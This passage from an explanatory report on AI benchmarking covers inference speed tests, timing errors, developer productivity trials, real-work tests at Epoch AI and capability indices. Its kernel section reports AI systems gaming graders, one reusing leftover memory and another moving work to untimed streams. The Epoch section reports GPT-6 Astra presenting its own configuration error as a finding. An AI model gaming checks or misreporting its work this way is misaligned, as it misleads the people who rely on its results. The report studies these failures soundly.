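Results can still be hard to compare. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a cluster of 512 AMD chips came first on the DeepSeek-R1 test in both the offline and server scenarios of the September 2026 round, while NVIDIA entered 288 chips. The larger cluster's win doesn't show which chip is faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* described a similar problem in the April round, in which chipmakers entered different configurations, models and scenarios.

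Software also affects the results. HardverFokusz.hu reports that NVIDIA's software improvements raised performance by up to 1.6 times between April and September. SemiAnalysis objects in *About InferenceX* that companies often enter software built specially for the benchmark that customers wouldn't run. SemiAnalysis has a competing benchmark to promote, but the objection is reasonable. A buyer can address it by asking whether the software in a winning entry is available.

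#### Throughput against speed per user

MLPerf Endpoints, introduced in 2026, tests a system through the kind of connection its customers would use. Companies run the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests and plot throughput against speed per user (MLCommons, 2026). The chart joins the measured points with steps because readers could infer from a smooth line that systems had achieved performance between those points when none had.

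NVIDIA (2026) used the November results to announce that its new Vera Rubin system delivers over ten times the throughput per kilowatt of its predecessor, the GB300. The comparison uses the Kimi K3 model and requires an average speed of at least 50 tokens a second per user. The Vera Rubin figures are provisional until MLCommons verifies them.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
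| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Speed per user (tokens per second) | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| P90 time to first token | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Throughput (tokens per second) | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Throughput per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The ratio is about 11, but it depends on the threshold. The GB300 might have served more users at exactly 50 tokens a second, but the comparison uses a measured point at 56.2. Vera Rubin's P90 wait is also twice as long as the GB300's. A buyer who needs nine in ten requests to start within three seconds would have to run Vera Rubin at a lighter load, which might reduce the gain.

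MLPerf Endpoints also checks that faster serving hasn't made the model's output worse. During the timed runs, it compares the model's tool calls with reference values, and a separate run measures the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark's faulty items matter less for this check than for ranking models, because they affect both the fast version and the original.

### Timing public services

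Artificial Analysis times models rented over the internet as a customer would, with no choice over the chips or the number of people sharing them. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes the method it has used since 3 November 2026. Every six hours, the firm sends the same varied prompts to every service. The four workloads are single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and an agent's task with many turns. The firm takes the median for each workload in each run, averages those medians over five days, and weights the workloads equally in the headline figure.

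Before the November revision, the firm measured output speed from the first piece of the answer, according to the definition in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard*. It now includes the initial wait, so system A would score about 95 tokens a second instead of 100. The drop is larger for short answers. If a service waits one second and then writes 100 tokens in the next, its measured speed falls from 100 tokens a second to 50. A chart that combined the old and new figures would show services slowing down even if they hadn't changed.

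Artificial Analysis also changed how it counts tokens. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. If one model's tokenizer splits a page into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,300, the first model writing at 100 tokens a second and the second at 130 both take 10 seconds to write the page. Artificial Analysis used to correct for this by counting every model's output with the same tokenizer. It now uses the counts that providers report, which include hidden reasoning that outsiders can't count. End-to-end times on the same tasks are a better basis for choosing between two models, because these times don't depend on how anyone counts tokens.

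The firm counts a failed request as a speed of zero. But because it takes medians, a service can fail a minority of requests with little effect on its headline speed, so customers need to look at its error rate too. The firm also sends all its requests from one Google Cloud region in the central United States, which may favour providers with servers nearby.

Providers have an incentive to recognise the firm's requests and treat them specially. The firm forbids providers to send these requests to reserved machines, process them in unusually small batches or serve a different version of the model. It checks by comparing results from its main account with results from accounts that look like ordinary customers', and it can remove providers that break the rules.

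### Comparing chips without timing them all

Nobody can time all the world's chips, so forecasters often estimate how much AI work they could do by adding up their FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations they can perform per second. This can mislead because memory speed often limits how fast a model generates tokens. A new chip with twice the FLOP/s but the same memory speed might serve a single user hardly any faster.

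*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index on 9 November. The index compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that improvements in inference performance can be much larger than improvements in FLOP/s.

Nine days later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for running agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, had grown by a factor of 2.6. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit arithmetic capacity therefore rose by about 77%.

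The estimate is of the chips' total capacity, but some chips may be idle or used for training. Users might not notice the growth if operators use the extra capacity to serve more people at the same speed.

### How timings go wrong

Skipping the warm-up is one of some easily made timing mistakes that produce errors of ten times or more. The first run of a program often includes one-off work, such as compiling code or loading weights. If the first of ten runs takes two seconds and the others take 0.1 seconds each, the average is 0.29 seconds, nearly three times the usual time. Testers normally do a few untimed runs first. They should time the first run too if users will face the same delay, for instance because the service shuts down between requests.

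A timing program can also stop the clock too early. The main processor hands a job to the graphics chip and immediately moves on to its next instruction. If the program stops the clock at that point, it may record a few millionths of a second while the chip is still calculating. To get the real time, the program has to wait for the chip to finish.

If a tester sends the same prompt 100 times, the service may process it once and reuse the cached work for the other 99, which would make it seem faster than it is on new prompts. Artificial Analysis avoids this by drawing on a large set of prompts. But banning caches would be unrealistic when testing agents, because they resend their growing history at every turn. NVIDIA reports that in the long coding and office sessions behind MLPerf Endpoints, the median history grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.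 A fair test lets the system reuse that history about as often as it could in real sessions.

Two services may also offer the same model at different precision. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the weight data the chip has to read from memory, which can nearly double the speed for a single user but may make the answers worse. MLPerf's minimum accuracy requirement limits how much quality a company can give up for speed in this way. For public services, Artificial Analysis runs a separate accuracy test on some widely served models.

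A load generator, the program that sends the requests, can understate delays if it waits for each reply before sending the next request. Suppose it is set to send one request a second for 100 seconds, each request normally takes 0.1 seconds, and the system freezes for 20 seconds partway through. The load generator records about 80 fast replies and one slow one, so P95 is 0.1 seconds. Real users would have kept sending requests during the freeze. About 20 of those requests would have queued, some for nearly 20 seconds, and P95 would have been about 15 seconds. The software engineer Gil Tene named this error "coordinated omission".

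To avoid this problem, the load generator has to send requests on schedule whether or not earlier ones have finished, as MLPerf's server scenario does. Tests that hold the number of simultaneous requests constant send fewer requests when the system slows down, so they are better for finding maximum throughput than for predicting waits during a sudden rush. A load generator can also be too slow to keep a large system busy, and the test then measures the generator instead of the system. MLCommons splits load generation among several processes to prevent this.

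### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on NVIDIA's chips. Sakana said its kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard toolkit. It tested them on tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark that compares a kernel's output with PyTorch's and then times both.

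Outside programmers soon found that some of the gains were false. One user tested a kernel that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster and found that it was about three times slower. It also gave the right answer only if PyTorch's version ran first. Apparently, the test had released the memory holding PyTorch's answer, and the kernel had received the same memory for its own output, with the answer still in it. The kernel could therefore pass the check without calculating the answer.

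Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have prompted a closer look. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the check, apologised and tightened the test. As with other shortcuts that satisfy a grader, the system need not have intended to deceive anyone. Sakana's method kept whichever kernels scored best, and a kernel could score very well by skipping the computation it was supposed to perform.

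Some KernelBench tasks were themselves faulty. One takes the largest number in each row and subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself, so the result is always zero. A kernel can skip the calculation, return zeros and be correct for every input. The only remedy is to remove or rewrite the task.

Another timing flaw emerged later in 2025, when the company DeepReinforce trained a model, CUDA-L1, to write kernels. Chips can work on several queues of instructions, or streams, at once, but the test timed only the main stream. In 82 of 250 tasks, the model's kernels moved work to other streams, so the timer stopped before that work was done. This made the kernels look 18 times faster overall. DeepReinforce fixed the test by stopping the timer only after every stream had finished.

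Newer tests guard against these failures. Robust-kbench, which Sakana researchers published in September 2025, runs kernels with varied input sizes and starting values, and uses language models to look for errors in the code. NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench (2026) runs each kernel in a separate process, fixes the chip's clock speed, clears its cache between runs and scans the code for known tricks. A tester can also fill the output memory with junk before each run, which would have exposed the kernel that relied on PyTorch's leftover answer.

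SOL-ExecBench also compares each kernel's time with the fastest time the hardware allows. Suppose a kernel must move 200 megabytes through memory that handles 2 terabytes a second. It can't finish in less than 0.1 milliseconds, so a recorded time of 0.01 milliseconds must be wrong. The comparison also helps readers interpret valid results, because a kernel can be many times faster than a badly written alternative and still be far slower than the chip allows.

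Even a real hundredfold speedup of one operation may make little difference to the people using a model. If the operation takes up 5% of the model's running time, the whole model becomes only about 5% faster.

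## Do scores predict how well and how fast real work gets done?

People who pay for a fast, high-scoring model usually hope to finish work sooner or do it better. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts such outcomes. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) describes it for AI agents as whether the score predicts performance in real use. To measure it, researchers need both models' benchmark scores and results from people who used the same models at work.

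Benchmark scores can rank models correctly by how much they speed up real work without showing how much time each one saves. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and a job that takes an hour by hand takes 58, 55 and 52 minutes with them, respectively. The ranking is correct, but the best model saves only eight minutes, much less than a manager would expect if they took its score to mean it could do four-fifths of the work.

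### How test tasks differ from work

Benchmark items are usually well specified, need little context and have answers that a program can check, because designers need to run thousands of attempts cheaply. At work, a manager may ask for "something like last year's report, but shorter", and the employee has to know what readers disliked about last year's. Benchmarks that imitate paid work also lack much of this context. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reviewed several of them in February 2026 and concluded, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, that progress on them will go along with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

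In some benchmarks, the agent talks to a customer, usually played by another language model. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

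Most benchmarks also test the model alone, while at work a person usually directs it and checks the result. Suppose a task takes someone a time *H* by hand, and directing the model and checking its answer takes a time *c*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, and the person starts again by hand when it is wrong, then

$$\text{expected time with AI}=c+(1-p)H$$

AI saves time on average only if *p* is greater than *c*/*H*, where *p* is the model's chance of success, *c* is the time a person spends attending to it, and *H* is the time the person would need to do the task by hand. Take a model that succeeds half the time and needs 25 minutes of attention, with the person doing the task by hand if it fails. A newcomer who would need 60 minutes by hand finishes in 55 on average, while an expert who would need only 30 finishes in 40. A benchmark score is at best an estimate of *p*, so it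 isn't enough to determine whether the model will save either of them time.

### METR's 2025 developer trial

METR found something like the expert's case in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. This makes the two groups of tasks similar on average, so a difference in completion times is good evidence of AI's effect. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

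Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), yet afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers surveyed by METR had forecast a saving of nearly 40%.

The result surprised METR too, partly because leading models could then complete 40% to 52% of the items in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, without help. But those items suit a newcomer with a written bug report. The developers in the trial already knew where to look in their code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they wasted some of the time they spent prompting it and checking its code.

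The slowdown result is now out of date. It applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects unusually well, and even then the confidence interval nearly included zero. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times remains more relevant, because it concerns how people judge their own speed.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR's researchers no longer trust the method.

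| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.2 |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero effect. The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

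Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A study can underestimate how much AI speeds up work if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a speed-up of about 1.35. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the researcher sees 80 hours fall to 72 and reports a speed-up of about 1.11.

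Some of the measurement problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the work without AI looks quicker than it was. Developers who ran agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, since they often did something else while the agent worked. Some said the finished code differed in quality, or in how many tests and notes came with it, so the times with and without AI weren't always for the same product.

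METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and it is very likely right about the direction of the error. The trial can't show how large the error is, because it has no times for the withheld tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, describing the data as suggesting "material acceleration" from recent models. That claim rests more on the withheld tasks and on interviews with developers than on the measured times.

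One way to reduce refusals to take part in such studies is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had the same task, which was to speed up a script for training a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants had less reason to refuse because nobody had to give up AI, and they could not withhold the task because it was the same for everyone. However, the pilot shows only how much the newer model adds to the older one. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind on which models do best.

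### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Developers in early 2025 rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, which suggests that professional code reviewers would find faults that automatic tests miss. METR has checked this twice. In a small review in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from projects like those in the developer trial. Its solutions passed the human-written tests in 38% of cases, but METR's staff judged none of the solutions ready to use as is, usually because they lacked documentation or tests, or because the code quality was poor.

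The larger review, which METR published in March 2026, used SWE-bench Verified. METR hired four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and showed them 296 repairs by five models, without saying who or what had written them. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the repairs, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each repair or ask for changes, as they normally would.

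The maintainers also judged 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them, since reviewers differ and standards change. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the 95 items in the sample. The maintainers would have accepted a repair on about 21% of the items, or a little over 30% after METR adjusted for fussy reviewers. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, so roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would have failed the review.

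The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human repairs, giving it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's published intervals leave this out. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment. There would still be a gap at either end of that range, but its exact size is uncertain.

Maintainers rejected some repairs for style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others were more serious failures that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. On many items, Opus 4 passed tests that 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but its code was poor. A buyer who upgraded because of the higher benchmark score would have got little more usable code from a first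 attempt.

The models in METR's review got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. None of the models is newer than September 2025. The review is strong evidence against reading a 60% score as "60% of real bugs fixed", at least for those models. It is much weaker evidence about what a 2026 model could do with repeated feedback from a reviewer.

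### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested newer models on a wider range of work in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart describe how six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own office, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

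For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff judged the AI models' work by the standards they set for one another. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model, and no model reliably met that standard.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements hasn't necessarily done 65% of the work, because it may have met the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, designed and ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. An editor would have to send that report back even if everything else in it were flawless. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart too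 crowded to read easily.

A model can also have a high average score but finish few tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model independently meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all ten only 35% of the time.

These models had very high scores on Epoch's own capability index that month. GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Fable 5.1 had 166. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were by then at the top of the index. The index may still be a good guide to which model will do the work best, but it doesn't show whether that model is good enough, because no score marks the point where an employer can stop checking the work.

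The test is harsher than it first appears, for two reasons. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An average over the remaining tasks will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, and will keep doing so if Epoch removes each task that models master. The test also measures whether AI can replace the person doing a task, so it doesn't show how much time a designer would save by starting from Fable's crowded chart. Still, 11 tasks judged by the people who normally do them are better evidence about work at Epoch than hundreds of neatly defined questions, even if they show little about work at a hospital or a law firm.

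### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written benchmarks resemble manual work less than they resemble office work. By mid-2025, the leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and governments worried that the models would let untrained people handle dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether those abilities carried over to helping novices with laboratory work, using a virus common in gene therapy.

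They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first took a short course in using language models, so that both groups would have similar skill with them. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions on how to reach them. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that form the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

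| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit on the main measure. Five people in the internet group finished. For the difference to be significant, about 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

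Other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI models grew cells about six days sooner and got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI. But the range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

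The trial also shows where the models' benchmark ability failed to help novices. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For the DNA task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice had no way of noticing. People with models ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

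Benchmark questions are well phrased, often by an expert, and the model only has to answer them. These participants had to work out what to ask, judge the answers and carry out the physical work themselves. High scores on biology tests therefore predicted poorly how many novices would complete the work in 2025. Current models are far stronger, and one that made fewer errors in the DNA task might change the result considerably, so this finding doesn't make them safe to ignore.

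### Trials, logs and self-reports

Randomised trials are slow and expensive, and the models in this one were already out of date when it was published. Researchers who want quicker or broader evidence of speed-up use records of people's work or ask people how much time they save.

| Method | What the researcher compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Similar people or tasks, with and without AI | Small, slow, and spoiled if people avoid the no-AI group |
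| Work logs | Recorded activity before and after people adopt AI, or across firms | Adopters may differ from everyone else, and activity isn't value |
| Self-report | A person's real week and an imagined week without AI | People may misjudge the imagined week |

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists as part of a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time into more research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

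The figure could be right, but METR's first trial gives reason for caution. Developers in that trial estimated the effect of AI just after finishing their tasks and were still wrong about whether it had saved them time. The scientists had a harder estimate to make, since they had to imagine a whole working week without a tool that nearly half of them use every day. In the biology trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped, while people who had them became less convinced.

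METR (2026), which runs its own surveys, calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence and says their worst flaw is that respondents have trouble with complicated numerical questions. In its survey, METR asks separately how much faster AI makes people and how much more value they produce. The distinction is useful because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, and each would have taken an hour by hand. Without AI, the researcher would have made only the two most important charts, so AI saved one hour rather than nine and added eight charts that weren't worth an hour of work each.

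Usage logs don't depend on people's memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking for a clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This is evidence that checking takes effort, but the logs don't show how long the same work would have taken without ChatGPT. Scientists who sign up for an AI plan are also probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

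Logs from many firms allow a fairer comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compares the change in output at firms that had just adopted the tools with the change at firms that had not yet done so. If weekly output rises from 100 to 130 at an adopting firm and from 100 to 110 at the others, the estimated effect is 20. The estimate is sound only if the adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the others, which may not be true if firms buy AI tools when they are already expanding.

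Chen and Stratton found that AI made coding more productive, but that the firms' software output rose by less than coding productivity did. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent more code back for changes, none of which would show up in a count of lines of code. Kwa (2026) makes the same point about Anthropic, where an eightfold rise in merged code doesn't mean eight times as much research.

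### When half the job gets faster

A simple calculation explains much of the gap between faster tasks and faster work. If AI makes a share *f* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

$$\text{speed-up of the whole job}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose half of a ten-hour job becomes ten times faster. That half now takes 30 minutes instead of five hours, but the other half still takes five hours. The whole job therefore takes 5.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster.

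| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI doubles the speed | AI makes it ten times faster | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Doubling the speed of 90% of a job saves exactly as much time as making half of it ten times faster. A benchmark of one skill can at best help to estimate *s*, how many times faster the affected part of the job gets done. The employer still has to find out *f*, the share of the job's time that part takes up.

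AI can also slow the remaining work, as it did in the firms Chen and Stratton studied. If a programmer spends half of the week coding, a fifth reviewing and the rest in meetings and planning, then coding ten times faster makes the whole week's work about 1.8 times faster. If reviews also take 50% longer, the overall speed-up falls to about 1.5 times.

This arithmetic applies when one person does every part of the job. When different people do different parts, the slowest stage limits total output. If a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and AI raises the number its scientists propose from 10 to 30, it still tests 10, and its backlog grows by 20 a month. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues fits this pattern, since the scientists reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI is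 helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

Bottlenecks can ease as organizations adapt to AI. The laboratory might use AI to choose the ten most promising hypotheses, so the same number of tests could produce more discoveries. Once it knows that ideas are no longer scarce, it might also hire technicians or buy robots to run more tests. A speed-up measured in the first months after a firm adopts AI may therefore be smaller than the eventual one, even if the model never improves.

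## Can benchmarks show how fast AI is improving?

AI companies use AI to speed up their own work, including making better AI. If better models shorten the time to the next improvement, progress could keep accelerating, so forecasters and governments want to know whether it is speeding up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate compares two amounts of improvement, but most benchmarks were designed only to show which model is better.

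### What "twice as fast" requires

Suppose three runners finish a marathon at 2:00, 2:01 and 2:30 in the afternoon. Their places form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order, so a reader who sees "first, second, third" can't tell that the last runner was far behind. The times of day form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, so they show that the second gap was 29 times as long as the first. The hours since the start form a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Of the three, only the ratio scale can show that one runner took twice as long as another.

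The claim that AI is improving twice as fast needs an interval scale because it compares two differences in capability, whereas the claim that a model is twice as capable would need a ratio scale.

Whether AI progress is speeding up can depend on the scale used to measure it. For example, a developer's best model might have a time horizon of one hour, then eight hours a year later, and 64 hours a year after that. The yearly gain rises from seven hours to 56, so progress becomes eight times as fast when measured in hours, but the pace is constant when measured in doublings, because the time horizon doubles three times each year. Both descriptions fit the same data and put the models in the same order.

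Measuring progress in hours gives odd results. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 53 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, at 11 hours 59 minutes. By this measure, that one update was a bigger advance than all the AI research before it. Doublings aren't equal steps either, although they seem more sensible. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute tasks were about as hard for models as 30-minute tasks.

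### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to have equal steps. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" whether it starts from 100 or from 140. The index combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. It uses a formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

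$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. Solving for *C* gives

$$C=D+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

When two models take the same benchmark, *D* cancels out of the difference between them. If α is 1 and the models score 27% and 88%, the logarithms are −0.99 and 1.99, so the models are about 3 units apart. If α is 2, the same scores mean they are about 1.5 units apart.

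Overlapping results let Epoch compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose the stronger of those two models scores 12% on a harder benchmark where a third model scores 50%, and α is again 1. The third model is 2 units ahead of the stronger model, which puts it 5 units ahead of the weaker one. In practice nobody knows the difficulties or the steepness in advance, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepness that best fit all the scores at once.

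The units are still arbitrary at this point. Doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every α would predict exactly the same scores. Epoch settles the matter by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set the freezing and boiling points of water:

$$\text{ECI}=130+20\cdot\frac{C-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous high. If the scale's intervals are sound, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable 5.2's score is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but that doesn't make it 16% more capable, because the scale has no true zero.

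The best models have gained about 14 points a year on this scale since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rate for models that don't do this at 6 points a year.

### Where the spacing comes from

The formula uses the S-shaped curve σ to convert scores into distances, and the choice of that curve is an assumption. Another common choice, the cumulative normal curve, looks nearly the same but approaches 0% and 100% more quickly. The table shows how far a model has to advance to raise its score, in each curve's own units.

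| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| From 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 0.68 |
| Second rise divided by the first | 1.66 | 1.11 |

Suppose a developer's models went from 50% to 73% in one year and made the smaller-looking rise from 95% to 99% in the next. An analyst using the logistic curve would report that progress had become 66% faster, while one using the normal curve would report 11%.

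A second benchmark on which both models score in the middle would help, but data alone cannot settle the spacing between models. An analyst could cube every capability value and redraw every benchmark's curve to match. The new version would predict the same scores and keep the models in the same order, but the gaps between them would be different. Epoch rules this out by assuming that all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape once shifted and stretched.

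Agreement between benchmarks does not justify the intervals either. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79), and Epoch AI gives this as a reason for using a single scale. But rank correlations use only the order of the models, so they support a single ranking without showing how far apart the models are.

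#### The November 2026 revision

Epoch changed the calculation in November, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the benchmark scores to calculate how probable each value is. The resulting margins are better justified, and Epoch can now state the chance that one model is more capable than another. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the ECI scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

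Those probabilities are about order. If the calculation assumes one shape of curve, its margins of error don't account for the possibility that the shape is wrong.

Perfect scores cause a related problem. The logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so a program may have to clip a perfect score to a slightly lower value. With an α of 1, clipping to 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) criticises the revised index for this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of clipping value will matter more as the leading models get more perfect scores.

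### The argument that the unit is missing

In August 2026 a critic of these charts argued that no existing measure of AI capability has a meaningful unit. A measure has one only if it accurately tracks some quantity and that quantity rises in step with what people mean by capability. Chess ratings meet the first condition, because a gap in ratings converts into odds of winning. But a model that beats another in 1,000 coding contests for each one it loses isn't a thousand times better at programming.

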